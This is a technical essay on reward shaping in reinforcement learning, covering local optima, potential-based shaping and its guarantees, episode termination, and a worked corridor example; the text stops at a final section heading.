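# Limits of reward shaping in reinforcement learning, and changing the environment's dynamics instead

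## How a learning agent gets stuck

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers train game-playing programs, robots and language models this way. Often the agent gets stuck, which means it settles on mediocre behaviour and stops improving although much better behaviour exists. The usual remedy, reward shaping, adds extra rewards during training to guide the agent. Another remedy is to change how the training environment responds to actions, where attempts begin, or which tasks the agent meets. Which remedy helps depends on why the agent is stuck, and people use "stuck" for at least three different conditions.

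### The formal setting

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function R(s, a), a distribution of starting states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The transition probabilities, or transition dynamics, give the chance of each next state s′ once the agent takes action a in state s. Nothing earlier in the history matters. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. One run from a starting state to the end of the task is an episode, and its return is the discounted sum of its rewards:

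G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) illustrates discounting with γ = 0.99: a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent has a slight incentive to reach the reward sooner. An optimal policy has an expected return at least as high as that of any other policy.

Reinforcement learning uses two kinds of value function. The state value Vπ(s) is the expected return from state s under policy π. The action value Qπ(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and following π afterwards. The advantage of the action is the difference Aπ(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s), which is positive when a has a higher expected return than the policy's average in that state.

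Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action. After each step from s to s′ with reward r, it moves the estimate towards that reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here η is the step size, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. Value spreads backwards from the reward, one state at a time. Murphy gives an example with three cells in a row, a reward of 1 at the end, η = 1 and γ = 0.9. The first episode gives the last cell a value of 1, the second gives the middle cell 0.9, and the third gives the first cell 0.81. Until the agent first reaches the reward, every estimate stays at zero. Q-learning converges to the optimal values if the estimates are stored in a table, the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. If a neural network replaces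 the table, the estimates may diverge.

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy has parameters θ, and the method repeatedly moves them in the direction that raises the expected return. For a softmax policy with one parameter per state and action, *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the slope as

∂V/∂θ(s, a) = dπ(s) · π(a|s) · Aπ(s, a) / (1 − γ)

where dπ(s) is the discounted share of its time that the agent spends in state s. The factors multiply. If the agent almost never visits s, or almost never tries a there, the slope is close to zero however large the advantage.

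Learning is hard when the reward is sparse or noisy. A sparse reward is zero almost everywhere and typically arrives only when the agent completes the task. A noisy reward varies at random, so a single observation is a poor estimate of the average. For example, a coin flip might give a reward of plus or minus 0.1. The average reward is zero, but after 25 flips the standard error of the estimated average is still 0.02, half the size of a genuine reward of 0.04.

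### Three conditions that go by one name

A local optimum is a policy that no small change improves, although a very different policy does better. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) gives an example in which an agent starts at the left end of a row of cells. Each period, the agent receives a penalty of 1 in the leftmost cell, 2 in any cell along the way and 0 in the rightmost, so over a long horizon it should cross to the right. A policy that always goes left never leaves the first cell, so changing what it would do in the other cells has no effect. Stepping right from the first cell raises the penalty from 1 to 2, and the policy then moves the agent back, so no small change improves the policy.

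Such traps can come from restricting the policies as well as from poor coverage of the states. In a two-cell example by Bhandari and Russo, the designer allows only policies that choose "right" with the same probability in both cells. Staying left costs 1 per period, staying right costs nothing, and each crossing costs 2. Always choosing "right" is optimal if γ exceeds 1/2. But an agent that rarely chooses it will cross, soon cross back and incur the crossing cost twice, so following the gradient reduces the probability to zero. Bhandari and Russo prove a result that rules out both traps in a finite MDP. Every point where the gradient vanishes is a global optimum if the starting states cover the whole state space and the learner may use any stochastic policy.

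A policy can also get stuck on a plateau, where the learning signal is close to zero in every direction even though the policy is not at a peak. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* constructs a chain of H + 2 states with four actions each and a single reward at the far end. If the policy picks the forward action with probability below 1/4 in every state and the chain is long enough, the size of the gradient is at most (1/3) to the power H/4. At H = 600 that is less than 10⁻⁷¹, while the policy falls short of the best return by at least 75. These are exact gradients, so averaging over more episodes would not help. Many of the higher derivatives are just as small, so methods that use curvature to escape flat regions also fail.

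Algorithms that deliberately seek out unfamiliar states, such as E³ and RMAX, solve the chain with a number of samples that grows only polynomially. The difficulty comes from following the gradient, and in the paper's analysis it depends on a ratio called the distribution mismatch coefficient. In the form used here, this is the largest value, across all states, of how often an optimal policy visits a state divided by how often the learner does. A small gradient proves that a policy is nearly optimal only if this ratio is moderate. In the chain, it grows at least in proportion to 4^H.

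Too little exploration is a defect of the data, because the agent has not yet seen the better outcome. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) calls this the problem of coverage and raises the question of when the data a policy collects are enough to improve it. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) proposes a way to measure the defect separately, using an ideal exploiter that makes the best possible use of everything the agent has seen so far. The exploration gap is the best achievable return minus the exploiter's return, and the exploitation gap is the exploiter's return minus the agent's. They add up to the regret, which is the best achievable return minus the agent's. An agent at a local optimum may have no exploration gap. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*,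 asks the corresponding question about learners built on neural networks.

The simplest remedy for missing data is ε-greedy action selection, in which the agent acts at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action that looks best. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an agent that only exploits may stay with suboptimal behaviour, while too much exploration wastes time. Single random steps often do not take the agent anywhere new. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) tried values of ε from 0.2 to 0.5 on a deep Q-learner that had stopped making progress, and the diagnostic curves were almost the same for each value. *Policy Gradient with Tree Search* (2025) notes that, in theory, the mismatch between the learner's policy and the optimal policy can grow exponentially with the number of states even under ε-greedy exploration.

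### The corridor game

Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2020), in *Environment Shaping in Reinforcement Learning using State Abstraction*, use a game small enough to work through by hand. The agent moves along a corridor of 15 cells, numbered here from 0 to 14. It starts in cell 0 and can move left or right, but with probability 0.01 it slips and moves the opposite way. A star in cell 14 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. A "plus" in cell 4 gives a reward of 0.04 and reappears in the same place after the agent collects it. A "dot" in a random cell gives a reward of plus or minus 0.1 with equal probability and then disappears. Episodes last at most 30 steps, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. A state records the positions of the agent and all three objects, which makes 15⁴ = 50,625 combinations. The dot's average reward is zero, so it adds noise but does not affect the expected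 returns below.

An agent that walks straight to the star arrives on step 14, for a discounted reward of 0.99¹³ = 0.878. It picks up the small object on the way, which adds 0.039. The total is about 0.92, and slips reduce it by less than 0.01.

An agent that hovers around cell 4 collects the small object on step 4, then repeatedly steps off and back on until step 30. Its 14 collections are worth 0.04 × (0.99³ + 0.99⁵ + … + 0.99²⁹), or about 0.48, assuming the object is back in its cell within two steps.

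Under this assumption, a player who could see the clock could earn slightly more than 1 by hovering for a while and still reaching the star in time, so walking straight to the star is not quite optimal. Kamalaruban and colleagues treat the straight walk as optimal, and their agent sees positions but not the clock. If episodes never ended, hovering would be worth about 1.95, more than reaching the star.

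An untrained agent wanders at random instead of doing either of these things. Its chance of reaching the star within 30 steps is 1.6% if the wall behind cell 0 holds it in place and 2.1% if the wall bounces it back a cell. The paper doesn't specify what happens at this wall. The agent reaches the small object in 81 to 89 episodes out of 100, usually more than once.

| Behaviour | Expected return | Chance of reaching the star in an episode |
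|---|---|---|
| Straight walk to the star | about 0.92 | almost 1 |
| Hovering at the small object | about 0.48 | about 10⁻¹⁷, through slips alone |
| Random walk | 0.10 to 0.12 | 1.6% to 2.1% |

Most of the random walker's return comes from the small object, which contributes 0.09 to 0.11, while the star contributes 0.012 to 0.017. But learning depends on comparisons between actions, so these totals alone don't determine which way the agent will learn to go. The most informative comparison is at cell 5, one step past the small object. Suppose 25 steps remain and the agent acts at random after its next move. Stepping back instead of on then gains about 0.07 in expected return from the small object and loses about 0.055 from the star, so turning back is slightly better.

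From about cell 7 onwards, the comparison reverses, and even a random walker does better to keep going. But the policy gradient weights each state by the time the agent spends in it, and the agent seldom gets this far. The only evidence for continuing is a large reward that the agent rarely receives. Even after 30 random episodes, the agent more likely than not has yet to reach the star. Until it does, every update is based on the small object and the dot's random moves.

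The process then reinforces itself. Suppose the agent has learned to turn back with probability 0.7 in every cell beyond cell 4, and leaves cell 4 in either direction at random. It now reaches the star, the experience it most needs to learn from, in fewer than 1 in 500 episodes. That is several times less often than at the start, while it collects the small object more and more often. Kamalaruban and colleagues report this outcome for their policy gradient learner, which settled on collecting the nearest object.

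The gradient is far from zero at the start, and near cell 4 it points towards the small object, so of the three conditions we can rule out a plateau. Poor exploration is a better explanation, at least early on. But 200 episodes of random walking would give at least a 96% chance of seeing the star once, and an ideal exploiter would need little more than that. A basic policy gradient learner does not remember past episodes. It uses each one for a single small update and then discards it, so the exploitation gap can remain after the exploration gap has closed.

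The hovering policy is, for practical purposes, a local optimum. If the hovering agent goes right with a small probability x in each of the cells 5 to 13, it loses about one small object per departure, so the loss is proportional to x. Reaching the star takes nine moves to the right, so the gain is proportional to x⁹, which is one in a billion at x = 0.1. Only a large change, made in all nine cells together, improves the policy. The policy is not strictly a local optimum, because an agent that slipped all the way to cell 13 would gain by stepping right, but slips carry it that far only about once in 10¹⁵ episodes, too rarely for any learner to discover the improvement.

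Too little exploration leads the learner to the small object, and it stays there because it has reached a local optimum. Adding random actions at this stage does little. A hovering agent with ε = 0.2 reaches the star in fewer than one episode in ten million. Even with ε = 0.5, when half its actions are random, it reaches the star in fewer than one episode in 2,000.

### What a designer could change

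Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents*, review the forms that outside help can take. A trainer may alter the rewards, the states or actions available to the agent, the policy itself or the way the agent explores, and in some methods the trainer modifies the environment directly. Advice on actions and direct edits to the policy work on the learner. The other interventions change the MDP, and the corridor offers an example for most of its parts:

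- **Rewards.** The designer could pay the agent for every step towards the star, or pay nothing for the small object.
- **Transition dynamics.** Slips could carry the agent towards the star more often than away from it.
- **Starting states.** Some episodes could begin a few cells from the star.
- **States and actions.** The agent could see only its own position and the star's, which reduces 50,625 combinations to 225.
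- **The whole environment.** Training could start in a corridor of five cells and lengthen it as the agent improves.

Designers can also change the discount factor and the time limit, but this carries the risk shown above, where hovering becomes the better policy without the limit of 30 steps. Any of these changes creates a training environment that differs from the original, and the policy must eventually perform in the original. There, an agent that learned in a five-cell corridor will still have to walk past the object in cell 4 to reach the star ten cells further on.

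## Potential-based reward shaping and what it guarantees

Rewarding the agent for progress, the change most designers would try first in the corridor, can leave it worse off. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle while riding it to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and losing none on the rest.

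Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the failure with four states in a row and a goal at the end. Each step between neighbouring states gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. Suppose the designer adds 3 for every step toward the goal. One step forward and one step back originally gave a total of −2. With the bonus, they give (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1, so a little over a hundred round trips give more reward than reaching the goal. The agent can always gain more by making further round trips, so it never has a reason to reach the goal.

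### Charging for the way back

The fix is to subtract exactly as much reward for a step back as is added for a step forward. Klassen gives the four states the values 0, 3, 6 and 9, and adds to the reward for each step the value of the state the agent enters minus the value of the state it leaves. A step forward still adds 3, but a step back now subtracts 3, so the round trip has a total reward of −2 again, as it did before shaping.

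Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general method, potential-based shaping. The designer picks a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state, usually higher for more promising states. On a step from s to s′ the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode with states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted extra rewards add up to

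[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The discounted sum of shaping rewards adds each state's potential when the agent arrives and subtracts it when the agent leaves, so only the terms for the first and last states remain. If the task never ends, with γ below 1 and a bounded potential, the last term shrinks to zero and every policy receives the same total, −Φ(s₀). *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) develops the comparison with physics that the name "potential" suggests. A conservative force does the same work along every path between two points, and F is the discounted counterpart of such a force.

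Without discounting, the shaping rewards around any loop sum to exactly zero. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that this claim needs more care with discounting. A loop of n steps that returns to s then yields (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s) in shaping reward. At γ = 0.99, a two-step loop yields about −0.02 if the potential of s is 1, and about +0.02 if the potential is −1. Even in the second case, unlike in the bicycle example, the agent gains nothing overall by looping. An agent that sets off from s at once receives −Φ(s) in extra reward over the rest of time. An agent that loops first receives (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s) for the loop and −γⁿΦ(s) for everything after it, which also adds up to −Φ(s), so the loop changes only the timing of the extra reward.

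Undiscounted reward totals can still mislead. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) splits F into the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) and a remainder of −(1 − γ)Φ(s′) on every step. If the potential is minus the scaled distance to the goal, the remainder is a small positive reward for each step the episode continues. Over an episode of 324 steps at γ = 0.99, these rewards can add up to 3.24 times the largest scaled distance.

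### Why the best policies stay the best

The proof takes only a few lines. The optimal action values of the original environment satisfy the Bellman equation, which equates the value of an action with its expected reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

Q\*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. On the right, add γΦ(s′) outside the maximum and take Φ(s′) away inside it, which changes nothing:

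Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

Now write Q̂(s, a) for Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s). The equation becomes

Q̂(s, a) = E[R + F + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)]

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped environment, so Q̂ gives the optimal action values there. In any given state, shaping lowers the value of every action by the same amount, Φ(s). The ranking of the actions therefore doesn't change, so the two environments have the same optimal policies. This property, called policy invariance, holds for any potential, including a badly chosen one.

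Klassen notes that the same identity holds for every policy π, with Qπ in place of Q\*, so a policy that is close to optimal in the shaped environment is equally close to optimal in the original. The identity also implies that every advantage Aπ(s, a) is unchanged, which has an awkward consequence for local optima.

The identity also shows that the optimal state value V\*(s) is a good potential. If Φ(s) = V\*(s), the optimal value in the shaped environment is zero everywhere, and the best action is the one with the highest expected reward on the next step. In the corridor without small objects or slips, the optimal value of cell x is 0.99^(13 − x). With this potential, a step to the right gives a shaped reward of 0 anywhere in the corridor, including the step onto the star, while a step to the left gives about −0.02. An agent that looks one step ahead therefore walks straight to the star,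 but a designer who knew V\* would not need to train an agent.

People often overstate the second half of the 1999 theorem. If an extra reward for transitions, F, is not of the potential form, then there exist transition probabilities and a base reward R for which no policy that is optimal with F is optimal without it. This result applies when the designer knows neither the dynamics nor the base reward. Ng and colleagues include this condition in their abstract with the words "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". In a particular, known environment, many other extra rewards may be harmless. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is also safe. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, traces the first half of the theorem to work by Porteus in 1975.

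Here is a rough argument for the second half. If F is not a potential difference, two endless routes from some state collect totals of F that differ by some amount δ. We can then choose an environment where the agent can take either route, and a base reward that favours the route with less F by δ/2. The agent should take that route, but adding F puts the other route ahead by δ/2.

The original theorem allows any dynamics. Jenner and colleagues show that the designer gains little from knowing which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Potential-based shaping is still the only additive reward that is always safe, provided that whenever a state can lead to two different next states, different actions can lead to them. The corridor meets this condition, so knowing that the agent moves only to neighbouring cells gives its designer no extra freedom. Bahrpeyma describes newer constructions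 that preserve the optimal policies without the potential form, for example by subtracting every bonus again before the episode ends, but each has its own conditions.

### The grid-world experiments

Ng and colleagues tested the method on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Klassen describes the set-up. The agent tries to move in one of four directions, succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise moves in a random direction. Each step costs 1, and there is no discounting. An attempt to approach the goal gains about 0.8 cells on average, since the random moves roughly cancel, so a state ten cells away is worth about −10/0.8 = −12.5. This gives the potential

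Φ₀(s) = −(distance to the goal)/0.8

where the distance counts horizontal and vertical steps. They compared it with half its size, 0.5Φ₀, and with no shaping.

In a second task, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. A rough potential for this task depends only on n, the number of subgoals completed. It is −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where t is an estimate of the total number of steps. The 0.5 reflects the assumption that the agent is, on average, halfway to the next subgoal. The potential rises by t/5 at each flag and stays constant until the next one, so the agent gets no guidance on the way. The experiments also included a more finely tuned estimate.

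Shaped agents learned faster in both tasks, and even the half-sized potential helped, so a potential doesn't have to be accurate to be useful. But these are favourable cases for the method. Both potentials come from a good estimate of V\*, which requires a designer who understands the task well. The agent also gets a reward of −1 at every step, so it gets information everywhere, unlike in the corridor, where the star is a sparse reward.

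### Shaping as a starting guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains how the shaping reward affects a Q-learner by comparing two learners that keep tables of action values and learn from the same experience. The first starts from some table Q₀ and receives the shaping reward. The second starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives no shaping reward.

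On the first step from s to s′, the first learner's update depends on its error term

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q₀(s′, a′) − Q₀(s, a)

The second learner's error term is

r + γ max (Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)) − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s)

Φ(s′) is the same for all next actions, so it can move outside the maximum, which makes the two terms identical. Both tables therefore change by the same amount and stay Φ(s) apart, and the argument repeats for every later step. Most rules for choosing an action, including greedy, ε-greedy and softmax selection, depend only on differences between action values in the same state. Under any such rule, the two learners choose each action with the same probability at every point in training.

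For a learner with a table, potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting with different values in the table. It provides a guess about how good each state is, which experience gradually overwrites. Wiewiora advises setting the initial values directly instead of adding a shaping reward. This isn't possible for a neural network, which has no table entries to set, and Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that the equivalence holds for neural networks.

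The result also connects shaping with exploration. Wiewiora points out that in tasks where the agent has to find a goal, a learner whose starting values are below the true ones may take time exponential in the size of the environment to reach the goal even once. If the starting values are above the true ones, the time is polynomial, at least in deterministic environments. An optimistic learner lowers its estimate of each action it tries, because the result is worse than it predicted, and then chooses actions it has not tried yet.

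In the corridor, a table of zeros is pessimistic because the true values are around 0.9. If every cell except the star's has potential 1, the potential contains no information about where the star is, but each ordinary step gets an extra reward of 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. Actions the agent has tried then look worse than those it has not, so it explores more widely. A potential that is too low has the opposite effect and can delay exploration for a very long time without changing the optimal policy.

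### Episodes that end

The telescoping sum leaves the term γᵀΦ(s_T), which vanishes only if the task never ends. In practice, most training runs in episodes, so the potential of the last state matters. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals, each one step away from a state with potential 0. The reward is 0 for entering the first goal and 100 for entering the second, so the agent should choose the second. With poorly chosen potentials of 1,000 for the first goal and 10 for the second, the shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, and the agent prefers the wrong goal whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

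Setting Φ(s_T) = 0 in the shaping reward for the last step solves the problem. The agent then loses on that step whatever potential it has accumulated, and the total is −Φ(s₀) again. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the final step, but that fails because the states just before the goals may also differ in potential. The zero-potential rule applies wherever an episode stops, including states where a time limit cuts it off, but a state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. Without discounting, it is enough for all final states to share the same potential, which is why Klassen's chain could have a goal with potential 9.

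The corridor shows what can happen when we overlook a time limit. Let the potential of cell x be x/7, so it rises from 0 at the start to 2 at the star. Suppose an agent walks to cell 12 and then paces between cells 11 and 12 until the 30 steps are over. The table gives approximate returns with shaping included.

| Behaviour | Potentials never set to zero | Zero at the star only | Zero wherever the episode ends |
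|---|---|---|---|
| Straight walk to the star | 2.65 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Hovering at the small object | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Pacing near the star | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0.04 |

In the last column, the returns are the same as without shaping. In the middle column, the designer has applied the rule to the star but not to the time limit, so pacing near the star earns a higher return than reaching it. This error shrinks as episodes get longer. It is at most 4% of the largest potential at the 324-step limit in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, but can be 74% after 30 steps.

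Even the correct rule can produce odd rewards at individual steps. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* describes a grid with lava that ends the episode, and a potential that falls from 0 at the goal to −1 at the far corner. Halfway to the goal, the potential is −0.5. A step into the lava from there takes the potential to zero and so earns 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns 0.12. Over a whole episode, the discounted shaping rewards add up to the same total whether the agent ends in the lava or at the goal, and only the task's own reward separates the two outcomes. But early in training, before the agent has found the goal, the shaping reward it sees is mainly the 0.5 for stepping into the lava.

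The rule also matters when two agents learn together. The counterpart of an optimal policy is then a Nash equilibrium, in which neither agent gains by changing its behaviour alone. In a two-step game with outcomes worth 10, −10 and 9, Grześ puts a large potential on the outcome worth −10, which creates a new equilibrium where both agents head for that outcome.

RMAX, the exploration algorithm that solved the long chain in the previous section, plans as if every unfamiliar state were a final state with the highest possible value. If the potential of these states is zero, shaping has no effect on where RMAX explores, however informative the potential is elsewhere. Grześ proves that a designer can steer the algorithm by giving unfamiliar states potentials of zero or more, with higher potentials for more promising states, and that this preserves the optimism RMAX depends on.

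### Potentials that change, and advice about actions

So far Φ has been fixed before training. A designer might prefer to improve it as the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the guarantee to potentials that change over time. The extra reward becomes

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

where Φₜ is the potential in force when the agent was in s and Φₜ₊₁ the one in force when it reached s′. On the next step the agent leaves s′, and the amount to subtract is again Φₜ₊₁(s′), so the sum still telescopes. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep refining a potential throughout training, with guidance from a model that processes both images and text.

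Bahrpeyma's survey of the theory describes two further problems. The first involves replay buffers, which store past transitions so that the learner can train on them again. If a program keeps the old potential for the state the agent left but computes a new one for the state it entered, the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee no longer holds. Recomputing both with the current potential temporarily restores the static form, but each revision of the potential slightly changes the learner's problem. The second problem arises when potentials are built from the learner's own value estimates. The guarantee then covers an enlarged process whose states include the learner's internal condition, and it does not automatically carry over to the original environment. Many current methods learn their potentials this way, so the term "policy-invariant" in a paper's title may not apply to the original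 environment.

A potential may also depend on the action, which suits advice such as "turn right here". The shaping reward F then becomes γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), and the same proof gives shaped values of Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s, a). But the amount subtracted now differs between actions in the same state, so the ranking of actions can change. To recover the optimal policy, the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back whenever it chooses an action.

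Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) tried to combine the two extensions so that a person could give any advice. Their method takes advice in the form of a reward for each state and action and learns a potential from it during training, starting at zero. They argued that the agent would only have to add back the initial potential, which is zero, so it could ignore the correction. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found that this was a mistake because the agent has to add back the current potential, which is zero only at the start.

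The method trains Φ to satisfy Φ(s, a) = −(advice) + γΦ(s′, a′), which rearranges to γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = advice. The left side is the shaping reward, so once Φ has converged, the shaping reward is just the raw advice, and the problem from the bicycle example returns.

Behboudian and colleagues confirmed this on a two-by-two grid, with a reward of 1 at the goal and an adviser that rewarded the agent for moving away from the goal. The agent never settled on the shortest path, even when they raised the initial rate of random actions from 0.1 to 0.5. It did settle on that path when they added back the correct amount. With good advice, however, the corrected method learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. This happens because good advice lowers the potential over time. The agent adds back the latest, lowest value, while earlier rewards reflected higher ones, so the correction penalises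 the actions the adviser recommended.

Their own alternative leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns ordinary action values, learns the value of the advice separately, and lets the advice influence its choice of actions with a weight that falls steadily to zero. In the small grid, it found the optimal policy despite bad advice. With good advice, it also learned faster than an unaided agent on a 20-by-20 grid and on the task of balancing a pole on a cart. But Behboudian and colleagues tuned the decay speed separately for each case, which weakens the comparison. In the small grid, the bad advice faded in 5 episodes and the good advice in 50, and someone who doesn't know whether the advice is good cannot make that choice in advance.

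### How little the guarantee says about speed

Bahrpeyma separates the question of whether a shaped environment's solutions also solve the original from the question of whether the shaped environment is easier to learn. The first question has precise answers. The second has only partial results, two of which come from analyses of particular settings. Laud and DeJong (2003) measured the number of decisions between an action and the next informative reward. If shaping makes this number small, learning time grows polynomially with the size of a critical region instead of the whole environment. Gupta and colleagues (2022) proved that certain shaped rewards reduce the number of samples that one exploration method needs. Neither result follows from the potential-based form of the shaping, and neither covers every potential.

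*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), which derives its potential from a language model's judgements, acknowledges that invariance concerns the set of optimal policies and that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount, for instance by drawing the agent away from the productive part of the environment. The paper leaves to future work whether the language model's potential speeds up or slows down learning.

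Adding a constant to the potential is perhaps the clearest case. In theory this makes no difference, since it changes every policy's return by the same amount. But Bahrpeyma cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko (2025) in which it made shaping measurably more effective for learners built on neural networks. The algebra in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* suggests how this can happen. Raising the potential by c lowers the reward for each ordinary step by c(1 − γ) and the reward for the last step by c. With c = 1 in the lava grid, the shaping reward for stepping into the lava from halfway is −0.5 instead of 0.5. But the shaping reward for the final step onto the goal is now about −0.9, so reaching the goal is worthwhile for the agent only if the task's own reward outweighs that.

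## Why potential-based shaping can leave local optima in place

Potential-based shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, so it cannot make a bad policy score higher than a good one. For the same reason, it has no effect on a learner that follows the exact policy gradient. If such an agent is stuck at the small object in the corridor, it stays stuck whatever potential the designer picks. Most practical learners depart from the exact gradient, and how they do so determines whether shaping helps.

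### From returns to gradients

Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π, averaged over the starting states, and J_Φ(π) for its expected return with shaping. The argument runs as follows:

1. If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, J_Φ(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s₀)] for every policy.
2. The exact policy gradient of J_Φ therefore equals that of J.
3. Every local optimum and every plateau of J is therefore also one of J_Φ.

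The first premise is the telescoping result from the previous section, which Jenner and colleagues state for tasks that never end and Grześ states for finite episodes. The policy does not affect where episodes start.

The second premise holds because the average starting potential does not depend on the policy's parameters θ, so its derivative with respect to θ is zero. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) reach the same conclusion in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* from the fact that shaping does not change any policy's advantage function.

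Learners have to estimate the gradient from sampled episodes. For each step of an episode, the simplest method, REINFORCE, multiplies the return from that step onwards by ψ(s, a), the direction in which θ must move to make the chosen action more likely. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) prove in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* that shaping does not change the average of these updates. Shaping changes the return from step t by −Φ(sₜ), and so changes the update by −Φ(sₜ)ψ(sₜ, aₜ). The probabilities of the actions in a state sum to one, so raising one lowers others, and the average of ψ over the actions is zero. The change to the update therefore averages to zero in every state.

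Their proof covers the update most software uses. This update drops a discount factor from the true formula and is not the gradient of any function. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) derive the same identity for language models, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token.

These published results concern gradients. The third step needs only the first premise. If expected return is the height of a landscape over all possible policies, shaping raises or lowers the whole landscape by the same amount. Peaks, slopes and flat regions stay where they were, and the higher derivatives don't change either. In the long chain from the first section, the gradient at H = 600 remains below 10⁻⁷¹ with any potential. The individual shaped rewards along the chain may be large, but their contributions to the gradient cancel.

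### The shaped corridor

The corridor example shows how the cancellation works. The potential is again Φ(x) = x/7, which rises with every cell towards the star, except that it is zero wherever an episode ends. An untrained agent stands in cell 5 with 25 steps left. Without shaping, stepping back towards the small object was about 0.015 better than stepping forward.

With shaping, a step to the right earns an extra 0.99 × 6/7 − 5/7 = 0.134, and a step to the left earns an extra 0.99 × 4/7 − 5/7 = −0.149. This favours going right by 0.283, far more than the 0.015 by which going left is better without shaping. But later shaping rewards cancel this advantage. Over the rest of the episode, they add up to −6/7 along every path from cell 6 and −4/7 along every path from cell 4. Discounted by one step, these totals favour going left by 0.283, so going left is still better by 0.015.

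The hovering policy remains a local optimum for the same reason. If the hovering agent goes right with a small probability p in each cell beyond the small object, it still loses about 0.44p per episode, while its gain from the star is still proportional to p⁹. Shaping changes neither the loss nor the gain, because an excursion and an ordinary stretch of hovering receive the same total shaping reward.

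### The potential left over at step 30

Suppose the designer sets the potential to zero at the star but forgets to do the same when time runs out. The return of an episode that runs out of time then includes an extra 0.99³⁰ × Φ(s₃₀), or about 0.74 times the potential of the agent's final cell.

This changes the gradient. For the untrained agent in cell 5, stepping right instead of left raises the expected leftover potential by roughly 0.06, enough to make continuing better than turning back. For the hovering agent, the term matters only at the last move, when departing means finishing in cell 6 instead of cell 4 and gaining 0.74 × 2/7 = 0.21. This gain is proportional to p instead of p⁹, so even a very small change in the policy produces it. But it offsets only about half of the loss of 0.44p, so hovering remains a local optimum.

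A steeper potential, rising by more than about 0.3 per cell, would remove this local optimum because the gain at the last move would exceed the loss. With Φ(x) = x/2, the hovering agent gains 0.30p by drifting right, so following the gradient moves it away from the small object.

However, it leads the agent to the wrong place. As with the gentler potential in the previous section, an agent that paces near the star until time runs out gets more than one that reaches it, here 4.48 against 0.92. Hovering gets 1.96, so the term that gives the stuck agent a direction to move in also makes reaching the star the worst of the three options. If the designer forgets the rule at the star as well, walking straight to the star is best again, at about 7.0. But the agent is then collecting a bonus for finishing close to the star, and the result is right only because this new objective happens to agree with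 the task.

### Learners that do not use full returns

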